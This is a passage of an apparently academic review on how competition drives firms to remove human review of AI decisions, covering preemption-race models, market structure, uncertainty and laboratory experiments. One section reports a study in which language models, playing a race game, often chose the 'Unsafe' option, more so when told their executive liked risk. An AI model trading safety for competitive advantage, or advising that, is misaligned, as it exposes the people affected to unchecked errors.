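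Fudenberg and Tirole show that both firms can wait and remove human review together if the gain from going first is small enough. In the example, this requires that a firm's profit while it is the only one to have removed review be at most about 17.5. If that profit is 18, going first at the best time is worth 102.0, compared with 101.2 from waiting together. Each firm would then plan to remove review alone in year 6.6, but the race to be first would bring the first removal forward to year 2.0. A small change in the leader's profit can therefore move the first removal by 15 years. Milliou and Petrakis find a similar pattern in their simulations, where joint adoption requires that the new technology not cut costs too much. When the cut is small, a rival soon follows, so the leader gains little from going first.

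Even with a profit of 16, the race remains possible. If each firm expects the other to race, the first removal comes in year 3.4 and each firm is worth 88.4. Joint removal at any date from year 11.0 to 17.0 is also an equilibrium. According to Hendricks, Fudenberg and Tirole give several arguments for treating the best joint date as the reasonable prediction. Both firms plainly prefer that date, but each has to trust the other to wait. Femminis and Martini (2007) are more skeptical, noting in *Spillovers, disclosure lags, and incentives to innovate. Do oligopolies over-invest in R&D?* that firms seldom adopt a technology simultaneously in practice.

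Two insurers that keep human review for years and then drop it in the same month may have been waiting for each other. They may also have ignored each other and found at the same time that review was no longer profitable. An observer can't tell which happened from the date alone.

### What it costs to remove review

In Reinganum's model, a firm pays for a new technology once, at adoption. Removing review also has one-off costs, such as software, testing and severance pay. But the largest cost may come from errors that nobody catches afterward, which continues year after year.

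The example can also describe such a firm. Suppose removal costs nothing up front, but unreviewed errors cost the insurer 30 a year at today's level of AI, and this loss falls at a rate of 20% a year as AI improves. If the insurer removes review in year *t* and never restores it, its future losses are worth 100e^(−0.2t) in that year. This is the cost curve used above, so all the dates and values stay the same. Steg's *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2016) gives the general rule for turning a falling adoption cost into a yearly flow.

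Without a threat from its rival, the leader removes review when its yearly error losses fall to 8, the amount it gains each year from removing it. In the race, it removes review while those losses are still 20 a year, and they exceed the gain for the next four and a half years. These losses include only what the insurer itself pays, and a charge for harm to customers would raise the cost of removing review early.

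Reinganum's assumption that the cost falls over time fits review well if AI keeps making fewer or cheaper errors. If error losses started at 30 but halved every year, the leader would remove review in year 1.9 without a race and in year 0.4 with one. Rivalry would bring the removal forward by a year and a half instead of 4.6 years, but errors would still cost the insurer 22 a year at that point. Faster progress therefore reduces how early review is removed, but doesn't make the AI any more reliable at the time of removal.

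Losses from errors also may not fall steadily. A new model may suddenly cut the error rate, and losses may then rise again as fraudsters learn what the software pays without checking. If firms expect such a rise, they have less reason to delay removing review, but also less reason to remove it at all.

### Whether the leader is committed

Fudenberg and Tirole's leader never goes back, and Steg traces its power to hold off a rival to that commitment.

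If the costs of removing review are one-off, paying them is enough to commit a firm to operating without it. An insurer that has spent 66.8 on automating its claims will stay without review, because restoring it would recover none of that money and would cut yearly profit from 18 to 10.

Running losses from errors have the opposite effect. In year 2.0 the leader earns 18 before errors and loses 20 to them, a net loss of 2. If it restored review, it would earn 10 again. If it could do so freely, and each firm chose what earned it the most at the time, neither would remove review before year 6.6. One would remove it then and the other in year 10.1, the same dates as under precommitment. A leader might accept losses to protect its position, but its rival could also remove review and wait to see which of them restored it first.

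Between year 2.0 and year 6.6, the leader's error losses exceed its extra profit by a total of 20.5, valued in year 2.0. The leader would therefore gain by restoring review for that period if doing so cost less than 20.5 and it could get its lead back in year 6.6. That amount is about two years' profit for an insurer that keeps review, and rebuilding a claims team would normally cost much less. To be committed to operating without review, the leader would need other reasons not to restore it, such as customers who signed up for instant payment and would leave without it.

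Some firms have brought people back after automating too much, although not all of these cases strictly involve review. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Ford automated its vehicle quality checks over several years and dismissed the long-serving engineers who had done them. In June 2026 it assigned 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, to work on quality. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna is also rehiring. Illingworth adds that 32% of US managers have rehired for a role they had cut because of AI.

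Firms can reverse such decisions, but doing so may take a long time. Ford took years to change course and then had to look for people with the right experience. Such a delay commits a leader somewhat, even if it would like to go back, because its rival can count on it to stay without review in the meantime. A firm that has kept its reviewers is much less committed, because it can send claims back to them. Keeping a small review team, which looked like cheap insurance in the earlier cost example, would therefore also weaken a firm's threat to stay without review.

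### Whether rivals can see it

Firms remove human review internally, so the change is harder for competitors to see than a new factory. An insurer can find out that its rival now pays claims in minutes, but usually not whether a handler still approves them, even if the rival calls its process "human-in-the-loop".

Even after an apparent leak, competitors may not know whether a firm has added human review. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon had begun requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The report drew on an internal email and a briefing. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

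If neither firm can see what the other does, neither can react. This is the situation Reinganum described. Hoppe notes that precommitment is equivalent to an infinitely long delay before firms learn of each other's moves. In the example, secrecy would delay the first removal of human review from year 2.0 to year 6.6, because going early can't make a rival wait if the rival doesn't know about it.

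Secrecy also makes it harder for firms to wait together. With a sole-remover profit of 16, an insurer that secretly removed review in year 8.0 while its rival kept to year 17.0 would be worth 108.8, compared with 101.2 if it waited, so the late equilibrium would not hold. Visibility can therefore hasten or delay removal, depending on how much a leader can gain.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. *Preemption Games with Private Information* points out that models of such races long neglected that firms keep their progress secret. An insurer that advertises payment in seconds for simple claims all but tells its rivals that nobody checks them, and the advertisement may be its best way to preempt. A bank that stops checking the internal reports its AI writes gives its rivals nothing to react to. Preemption should therefore be more likely where customers notice the faster service or lower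 prices that removing review makes possible.

### How long a lead lasts

In the race, the leader has the market advantage for eight years because the follower faces the same cost curve and waits for it to fall. A real insurer might catch up much faster by buying the same claims software or by studying which cases its rival pays automatically.

Femminis and Martini add this kind of learning to the model. Their follower pays less than the leader did, but only after a delay, because it can't immediately copy what the leader has learned. The shorter the delay, the less valuable it is to lead, so the first firm has less reason to rush. Femminis and Martini cite average delays of 3.37 years in the United States and 2.03 years in Japan for unpatented improvements to production processes.

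Learning changes the timing in the example. If the sole remover's profit is again 18 and the follower can copy the leader after two years at half the usual cost, removing review in year 2.0 is a bad idea, because the rival would catch up in year 6.6 and pay much less to do so. Leading becomes as good as following only in year 6.5, when the first firm removes review. The second does so two years later, and each firm is worth 97.5. Easy copying therefore undoes nearly all of the acceleration that the race caused.

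If copying is cheap enough, each firm prefers that the other go first, so both wait. In *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014) find the same result in a model of firms entering a growing market, where firms race only when imitation is expensive. The firms' combined value is highest at intermediate imitation costs, when they neither race nor wait.

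Much of what a rival could copy from the first firm to remove human review is knowledge about errors. An insurer that stops reviewing small claims learns which ones the software gets wrong and what fraudsters try. If its rival can learn this from press reports, court cases or a shared software supplier, the rival avoids mistakes that cost the leader money. If the knowledge stays in the leader's own claims records, the rival has to make many of the same mistakes, and the lead can last.

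A follower may also overtake the leader. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can sometimes preempt a rival, depending on whether the firm behind can leapfrog the leader. An insurer that waits for a better AI model might leapfrog its rival by removing review later with fewer errors, then advertising both speed and accuracy. The leader could buy the same model, so waiting gives the follower an edge only if the leader is slow to replace its existing system.

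## How market structure and uncertainty change the race

Competition can lead two identical insurers to remove human review years earlier than is good for either of them, even when both know what they will earn without it. Few markets fit this description. Some have one dominant firm, others have hundreds of small ones, and an insurer seldom knows in advance whether its software can work without review.

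### From one firm to two

Suppose a single company owned both insurers in the earlier example and ran them as separate brands at unchanged prices. Removing review at one brand would raise that brand's yearly profit from $10 million to $18 million but cut the other's from $10 million to $7 million. The owner would gain $5 million a year, instead of the $8 million a separately owned insurer would gain, so it would wait until a year's delay saved only $5 million, which happens in year 9.0. It would never remove review at the second brand, because that would add $4 million a year there and cut the first brand's yearly profit by $7 million.

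In the model, a monopolist first removes review in year 9.0. Firms with separate owners do so earlier because they ignore the business they take from each other. The first removal comes in year 6.6 if the firms' dates are fixed and in year 2.0 if they race. Business stealing therefore brings it forward by a little over two years, and preemption by another 4.6. A real monopolist might remove review before year 9.0, because it could also change its prices and spread the cost of the software over more claims.

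### Three firms

A third insurer makes the outcome harder to predict. The example below keeps the same removal cost and discount rate and shows yearly profits in millions of dollars.

| Insurers that have removed review | Profit of each insurer without review | Profit of each insurer with review |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 |
| One | 20 | 10 |
| Two | 16 | 7 |
| All three | 11 | – |

After one insurer removes review, the other two face the same choice as the two rivals in the case where a firm earned a profit of 16 by being the only one to have removed review. Those rivals could race, with one removing review in year 3.4 and the other in year 10.1, or wait and remove it together in year 17.0.

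If the remaining two insurers always race, no insurer wants to remove review long before they do. An insurer that removed review before year 3.4 would earn 20 a year for a while, 8 more than at the start, but even in year 3.4, waiting another year would save about 15 in removal costs. So two insurers remove review on the same day in year 3.4, and the third follows in year 10.1. Each is worth 94.1, compared with 120 if none of them ever removed review. One insurer would go ahead alone only if a sole remover earned more than about 27 a year.

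When several insurers drop human review in the same month, which economists call clustering, they may have been racing to be the second to do so. Economists often explain clustering by firms learning from one another or by a technology that becomes more useful as it spreads, but neither explanation applies here.

Rent equalization can also fail with three firms. Suppose insurer A has usually moved first, and everyone expects the other two to wait if A removes review first but to race if B or C does. A then removes review in year 6.6, and B and C follow in year 17.0. A is worth 131.1, and B and C are worth 110.9 each. B would be better off in A's position, but if it removed review slightly before A, A and C would race and B would be worth at most 108.6, less than it gets by waiting.

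With three firms, the leader's profit depends on how the other two respond to each other after it removes human review. The same market can therefore see its first removal in year 3.4 or in year 6.6, and the threat of preemption has no effect on the later date. This variation can't occur with two firms, because the only follower picks the same date whichever firm went first.

### Many small firms

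In a market with hundreds of insurers, no single firm can delay the others by removing review first. Suppose removing review adds 8 to an insurer's yearly profit when nobody else has done it, and the gain shrinks steadily to 4 as others follow and premiums fall. All amounts, including the removal cost, are now in thousands of dollars. The first insurers remove review in year 6.6, half have done so by year 8.0, and the last do so in year 10.1. An insurer that removed review in year 2.0 would pay far more to do it and would not delay any of its competitors.

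Reinganum proved that identical firms adopt a new technology one after another, even when their number grows without limit. Hoppe describes a model by Götz in which each firm is too small to affect the others' profits, which rules out preemption. Larger firms adopt sooner in that model. A large insurer may therefore remove human review before small insurers do, without trying to preempt them.

Rivals can still influence one another through the market as a whole. If customers come to expect instant payment, the gain from removing review may rise from 4 to 8 as more insurers remove it, instead of falling from 8 to 4. All the insurers would then remove review at the same time, on whichever date between years 6.6 and 10.1 they expected the others to choose. Each would be trying to match its rivals, not preempt them.

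One firm's use of AI can make adoption more or less urgent for other firms, depending on what the AI does. *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022) models a market of many small firms that can use AI to forecast demand and produce more when prices will be high. As more firms adopt it, supply follows demand more closely, so prices swing less and the forecast loses value. In Gans's worked example, the gain from adopting falls by more than half between the first firm and the last. Adoption can also raise the profits of firms without AI if adopters produce less on average.

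Gans contrasts forecasting with ordinary cost-cutting innovation, and removing review is closer to the latter. It makes each decision cheaper, so it probably lowers prices and hurts the firms that keep review. But lower profits don't by themselves give those firms more reason to drop review. An insurer that loses money as premiums fall will remove review only if doing so leaves it better off.

### Competing on price or quantity

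Suppose two companies process identical claims for insurers and compete only on price. With human review, each claim costs either company $10. If one company removes review and cuts its cost to $7, it can charge just under $10, win all the business and keep almost $3 per claim. If the other then removes review too, the price falls to $7 and neither makes a profit. The second company would therefore gain nothing by removing review, so it won't spend the money to do it.

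The leader's advantage is therefore permanent, so companies race to remove human review much earlier. If the $3 margin brings in $8 million a year, the lead is worth $80 million at a 10% discount rate. Each company is willing to go first once removing review costs less than that, which happens in year 1.1 with the usual cost curve. Without a rival, the leader would have waited until year 6.6. Removing review so early costs the leader as much as the lead is worth, and insurers still pay about $10 per claim for work that nobody checks.

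*Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (Riordan and Salant, 1994) finds that when two firms can upgrade repeatedly and compete on price, one firm makes every upgrade and its discounted profit is zero. In the case of human review, each upgrade could end the leading firm's human checks on another class of claims. *Regulation and Preemptive Technology Adoption* (Riordan, 1992) finds that price and entry regulation often slows adoption by making preemption less attractive.

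However, *The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) shows that this result requires technology to improve on a predictable schedule and firms to take turns deciding, with almost no time between turns. If any of these conditions fails, the firms usually leapfrog each other. The firm with higher costs buys the newest technology and takes the lead, and prices fall in steps. Firms still invest too often or duplicate each other's investments, but in the paper's examples the median outcome achieves over 95% of the possible gains.

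Leapfrogging seems to fit AI better, because Iskhakov and colleagues consider firms that buy technology from outside suppliers, as many insurers do, and because new AI models arrive at irregular intervals with gains that are hard to predict.

Firms may instead compete on quantity, by deciding how much to supply and letting the market set the price. Riordan and Salant note that their result may not hold in that case. Milliou and Petrakis compare the two kinds of competition when products differ and firms fix their adoption dates in advance. Under quantity competition, when a firm adopts and cuts its costs, its rival supplies less, which helps the adopter. Under price competition, the rival cuts its price, which hurts the adopter. But the adopter's sales also grow more under price competition, so its lower cost applies to more units.

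Which effect wins depends on how similar the products are. Milliou and Petrakis measure similarity by a number between 0, for unrelated products, and 1, for identical ones. Price competition leads to an earlier first adoption only when this number exceeds

2 / (2 + δ)

where δ is the cost cut divided by the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the original unit cost. For a δ of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.95, so the products must be nearly identical. The second firm always adopts earlier under quantity competition. Fierce price competition alone is therefore weak evidence that firms will drop review early. Standard car policies on a comparison website may come close to the threshold, but health plans with different doctors and hospitals probably don't.

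Milliou and Petrakis also ask whether firms adopt cost-cutting technology too early for society. The first firm to adopt does so too early when firms can react to each other and sell close substitutes. The second can also adopt too early if the products are close substitutes and the cost reduction is modest. In all other cases firms adopt too late, because customers gain from lower costs and firms ignore part of that gain. This calculation leaves out external harm, so a firm could remove human review too early even if the removal counts as late by this standard.

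### Competing on quality

An insurer could also keep human review for longer and market itself as more accurate than its rivals. In *Better Late Than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) study two firms that can each keep improving a product until they decide to sell it. Sometimes the firms race to be first. In other cases, which the paper calls maturation equilibria, one enters early with a poor product while the other keeps improving and later sells a better one. The later firm earns more over its lifetime, and the first enters on its preferred date, so neither rushes to preempt the other.

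In their worked example, maturation occurs only if customers differ widely in how much they will pay for quality. Hoppe reports later work with Lehmann-Grube that qualifies the example. Both firms always prefer to be first if quality improves at no cost to them, but if they must spend enough on research to improve it, the later firm earns more and the first adoption happens later.

The effect on human review may depend on where better accuracy comes from. An insurer that waits for its supplier's next model gets the improvement at almost no cost, which favors a race. If it must label thousands of old claims and test its software on them, waiting may be more profitable. Before filing a claim, few customers can tell which insurer makes fewer mistakes, so speed may be easier to sell than accuracy.

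### Letting a rival find out first

Hoppe adds uncertainty about whether the technology works to the two-firm race. The technology raises profits with probability *p* and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Neither firm knows which will happen until one adopts it, and then both find out immediately. The follower therefore adopts only if the technology works, while the leader pays for it either way.

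In the example with profits of 10, 18, 7 and 11, the leader's advantage over the follower becomes

L − F = p[110(x − z) + 100z³] − 100x³

As before, *x* is the present value of a dollar received when the first firm removes review, and *z* is that of a dollar received in year 10.1. The bracket contains the leader's extra profit and the follower's cost of removing review, which both arise only if the software works. The last term is the leader's cost of removing review, which it pays whether or not the software works. As *p* falls, the advantage shrinks and then disappears.

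| Chance that the software works | First removal | Value of leader | Value of follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Year 2.0 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| 95% | Year 2.4 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 60% | Year 19.6 | 100.6 | 100.7 |

When removing review has a 60% chance of success, each insurer would rather wait for the other to go first. One removes review in year 19.6, and the other follows at once if the removal works. Both are better off than if they had been certain of success, because they would then have entered an expensive race.

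Hoppe finds a single threshold probability at which the race turns into a waiting game, and both firms' values jump as *p* falls past it. The change is less abrupt in this example because, as explained earlier, these insurers can also wait together. They race when *p* is above about 94%. When *p* is below about 63%, following is worth more than leading at every date. Between those values, either outcome is possible.

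Firms can keep human review in place while they wait to see whether removing it works for someone else, even if each would drop it when acting alone. Suppose two insurers don't take business from each other and decide once a year whether to remove review. Removal gains an insurer $40 million if the software works and loses it $30 million if the software fails, and the chance of success is 60%. An insurer on its own expects to gain $12 million, so it removes review immediately. If another insurer goes first, it can expect $24 million before discounting by following only after a success. If both insurers behave alike and discount future gains at 10% a year, each has a 10% chance of removing review in any year while neither has done so. After five yearly decisions, there is still a 35% chance that both have kept it.

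Hoppe surveys several models of this kind. In Mariotti's model, firms may never adopt. In Kapur's, each adoption gives only a partial signal, so the remaining firms revise their beliefs and start a new waiting contest. In Hoppe's own later model, firms also search for information themselves, and a duopolist may demand better prospects than a monopolist before going first. This can happen even where the first mover has a large advantage, because a duopolist with a smaller share of the profits loses less by waiting.

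Suppose one insurer stops reviewing small claims, and fraudsters learn which photographs its software accepts. Its losses double, so a rival that was about to do the same keeps its claims handlers. The rival learns most from this failure if it planned to use the same software on similar customers, and less if the first insurer's poor records were the cause.

Hoppe assumes that both firms learn whether a technology is profitable as soon as one of them adopts it. Where errors take years to appear, as in lending, rivals could copy a failure before it becomes visible. The first firm may also hide its losses. If that firm can restore review cheaply after a failure, though, it loses less by going first and has less reason to wait for a rival to do so.

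A more serious problem arises when the harm falls on customers. In this model, "works" means that profits rise, and wrongful refusals that nobody appeals can raise profits. Rivals would then see a success and copy it, so learning from a competitor's mistakes protects the public only from mistakes that cost the competitor money.

### Piloting and profitable delay

A firm has options besides removing all human review or waiting for a rival to try it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. Deployment earns money at once, but the installed system captures only part of later improvements in AI. A pilot earns nothing now but builds skills that make a later deployment more valuable. Waiting costs nothing, but the firm doesn't learn from it.

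In Tewari's illustrative example, faster AI progress can delay full deployment. Today's AI has a quality of 1, and a system installed now captures 20% of any later improvement. If the firm expects quality to reach 1.8, deploying now is worth −0.098, a pilot 0.117 and waiting 0.014. If it expects 2.4, the value of deploying now rises only to 0.016, while the pilot's rises to 0.726, because a firm that runs a pilot can install the improved system later. If a system installed now captured 90% of the improvement, a firm still expecting 2.4 would gain 0.947 from deploying now, more than from the pilot.

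This model includes competition only as a loss that a firm suffers by delaying deployment. At an expected quality of 2.4 and 20% capture, immediate deployment is better than running a pilot only if the firm would lose more than 0.71 to rivals during the pilot. Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, leaves races between several adopters to future work.

An insurer could run such a pilot by having software record a decision on each claim while human handlers make the decisions that count. This keeps human review in place and measures how often the software would have been wrong. The insurer then has less need to wait and see whether a competitor's automation fails, and it can keep the results private. A pilot could therefore shorten the time firms spend waiting for one another to remove review, though the first to do so would have better information than it would without a pilot.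 The results may become less useful when the insurer adopts a new model, because error rates measured on the old one may no longer apply.

Firms can also profit from the delay itself. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) models two firms that earn money while they wait, where one firm's move can raise the other's earnings. For example, two shops hold old stock that has become more expensive to replace. When one raises its price, the other wins customers at the old price, but its stock also runs down faster and may run out. The last firm to move incurs a penalty for this. In equilibrium, each firm picks its date at random, because a rival that knew the date could exploit it.

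Some of this could apply to an insurer that keeps its claims handlers. When a competitor drops review, customers who want a person to look at their claims may switch, which makes review more profitable for a time. The extra claims put more strain on the handlers, and if enough of them quit, the insurer may have to automate in a hurry. But handlers aren't used up like stock, and an insurer can hire more. Stańczak and Struski also assume that firms commit to their dates in advance. If firms could revise those dates freely, the predicted pattern might not hold.

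### More rivals, smaller shares of the damage

Competition can lead to too much automation even when nobody gains by being first. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model *N* identical firms that each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves *s*, but further tasks get harder to automate, at a rate *k*. Displaced workers spend less on the industry's product, which costs the industry ℓ in revenue per task. Since the firms share revenue equally, the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N. It therefore automates a share of

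α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

Together, the firms would earn the most at (s − ℓ)/k. The excess is the difference:

ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

In the paper's example, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. With the wage and *k* both set to 1, *s* is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Excess over the firms' joint optimum |
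|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0 points |
| 2 | 52.5% | 17.5 points |
| 7 | 65% | 30 points |
| Very many | 70% | 35 points |

The excess reaches half its maximum when a monopoly becomes a duopoly, and adding firms beyond seven changes it little. Free entry doesn't remove it. Higher AI productivity increases it because each firm also hopes to take market share from the others.

In what Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call an arms race, all firms choose their level of automation once, at the same time, and each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. The model therefore predicts how much firms automate but not when, so it doesn't describe a preemption race, in which firms try to move before their rivals.

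The harm also differs, since it comes from lost demand among people who lost their wages, not from unreviewed errors. The figures suit a whole economy better than a single industry, because few claims handlers spend half their income on insurance. If they spent 5%, the excess would be at most 3.5 points. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single-sector model understates the problem, because layoffs also reduce spending in other industries. But a monopolist in one industry would ignore losses in the others too, so the number of competitors would matter less.

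When an error hurts a whole industry, each firm has less reason to keep review if more firms share the damage. Suppose removing review saves an insurer $2 million but costs the industry an expected $12 million in lost business, because a scandal over wrongful refusals would put people off buying insurance. If the loss falls evenly, an insurer with three equal competitors bears $3 million of it and keeps review, while one with eleven bears $1 million and removes it. Where firms differ in size, the smallest would have the least reason to keep review.

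An agreement among some of the insurers would help only partly. If six of the twelve agreed to act together, they would take $6 million of the damage into account and keep review. The other six would still remove it, and each insurer in the agreement would gain by leaving it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find the same weakness in agreements to limit automation. They favor a tax equal to the loss each automated task imposes on rivals.

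This reasoning fails if customers blame only the insurer that made the error, because that insurer then bears the whole loss. It also doesn't apply to external harm, which a monopolist ignores too. Similarly, in the model, a planner who cares about workers' incomes as well as profits wants still less automation, and the size of that further reduction doesn't depend on the number of firms.

### Predictions by type of market

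The years in the table come from the invented examples and are useful only for comparison with one another.

| Market feature | Predicted timing of removal | Assumption the prediction needs |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | Late, in year 9.0 | The owner counts what one brand takes from the other |
| Two firms and a valuable lead | Early, in year 2.0 | Each firm sees the other's move, reacts quickly and can't easily restore review |
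| Three large firms | Two together in year 3.4, or one alone in year 6.6 | Firms share an expectation about what happens after the first removal |
| Many small firms | Gradual, from year 6.6 to year 10.1 | No firm can change another's best date, and the gain shrinks as others follow |
| Identical services sold on price | One firm very early, in year 1.1, and the other never | AI improves predictably, and firms take turns with almost no delay |
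| Competition on accuracy | No rush, and the later firm may earn more | Customers can judge accuracy, and improving it costs the firms money |
| Serious doubt about the software | A long wait, then quick imitation of a success | The first removal shows everyone whether the software pays |
| A useful pilot is possible | Full removal comes later | The pilot's lessons last, and rivals take little business in the meantime |
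| Errors damage the whole industry's sales | More removal with more firms, but no predicted date | Each firm bears only its market share of the damage it causes |

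## Experiments on racing and on reviewers

The models predict that a firm will give up human review early if a rival might do so first, but they assume that people calculate years ahead and expect their rivals to do the same. Experimenters can test whether people behave this way by paying them to play the games that the models describe. Other experiments compare AI working alone with people who use its output, and so measure what a firm loses by dropping review.

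### Students in a preemption game

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), in *Preemption Games*, found that competition made people invest much sooner. The details here come from the working-paper version, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), which reports on 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student watched a jagged line showing the value of an investment, which started at 50 points and tended to rise. A student who pressed the space bar to invest earned the current value minus a private cost, which the computer drew at random between 50 and 80. The opportunity could also vanish at any moment, on average after about half a minute in some sessions and just over a minute in others.

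The students first played ten rounds alone. For the next 25 rounds, groups of three shared one opportunity, and whoever invested first took all of it. In theory, a student playing alone with a cost of 50 should wait until the opportunity is worth 75 in the short sessions and 90 in the long ones. With two rivals, the same student should invest when it is worth 60 or slightly less.

When the students played alone, the median value at which they invested was about 80 in the short sessions and 87 in the long ones. With rivals, it was 66 or 67 in both kinds of session. The student with the lowest cost won roughly 80% of the contests, and the one with the highest cost won fewer than 5%.

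Students with rivals behaved much as the theory predicts, but students without rivals mostly invested sooner than they should have. Impatience alone can make people move early, so a firm that drops human review too soon may be doing so out of impatience rather than because of competition.

The students also hurried more with practice. At first they invested when the value was about 7 or 8 points above their cost, and this margin shrank by 0.1 to 0.2 points per round. In the long sessions, they still hurried somewhat after the competition ended. They played ten more rounds alone and invested at an average value of 79, compared with 96 before they had met any rivals. Anderson and colleagues attribute the drop to the rounds in between. There was no such drop in the short sessions, so the evidence of a habit is weak, but an insurer that has learned to hurry in one market might also hurry in another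 where it has no competitors.

The game was harsher than most markets because the losers got nothing. In the earlier two-insurer example, the follower was worth nearly as much as the leader. The students also learned only after the round whether a rival had invested, so they couldn't make a rival wait by moving first, as firms can in Fudenberg and Tirole's race. The experiment supports the general claim that rivals make people move early, but it doesn't test rent equalization.

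People can also play waiting games roughly as the models predict. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, ran about 3,800 contests in which firms in an overcrowded market each waited for another to leave. The firms left close to the predicted times, and the less efficient ones tended to leave first.

### Safe and Unsafe in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a choice closer to dropping a safety check. Their main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned them 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the other player did.

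The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows a player's expected earnings from a nine-round race if both players made the same choice in every round.

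| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At the two higher risks, a player who had to choose one action for the whole race would do best to choose the same action as the other player. But players chose again every round, and a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice carried only a 10% chance of a setback and was worth 99.4 points. Both players therefore had a good reason to be slightly unsafe.

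From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and their other findings come from exploratory analysis.

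The clearest of these findings is that players are more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival has just chosen it. In the fullest model, if a player who has just chosen Safe would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next, the rival's choice of Unsafe raises that chance to about 65%. In the model the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the effect is about half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore be a difference between pairs.

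The finding in the paper's title is weaker. If both players have just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raises a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 57%. This result is barely significant in one version of the model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern reverses after a player's own Unsafe choice, when players who are ahead are somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

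The payoffs could also explain why players who are behind take risks. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 points at no risk. An insurer that removes human review pays for its errors whether it is ahead or behind, so it has less reason than such a player to take risks.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased unsafe play. It also didn't assign positions at random, and players who were ahead had often got there by choosing Unsafe. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) vary the players' starting positions in a laboratory patent race. Using this method would better test whether falling behind makes people less careful.

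### Language models in the same race

A manager might ask an AI system whether to drop review before a competitor does. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the AI race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. It was 56% for people, who differed from one another far more than copies of most models did.

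Instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. The researchers tried six descriptions of the company's executive, from very cautious to very fond of risk. In the models they tested this way, replacing the most cautious description with the least cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A manager who describes the firm as bold could get very different advice from one in the same market who describes it as careful.

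Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Stronger models probably do better, so this is weak evidence about the advice a firm would get from them. It does show that a model can recall the rules of a market correctly and still be wrong about where the firm stands in it.

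The results suggest another way for firms to drop human review at the same time. Two insurers that consult the same model and describe themselves in similar terms may get the same advice and act on it in the same month, even though neither is reacting to the other. The experiment doesn't test this, because the models made the choices themselves and no manager had to decide whether to follow their advice.

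### What people add to an AI's answer

Whether removing reviewers early does harm depends on how much they were contributing. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to human review.

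The results use Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54.

Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference:

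| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Removing the people would raise accuracy by 4 points on the hotel reviews and lower it by 17 points on the birds, even though the AI is equally accurate on both. A firm that looks only at its AI's error rate therefore can't tell how removing review would affect accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

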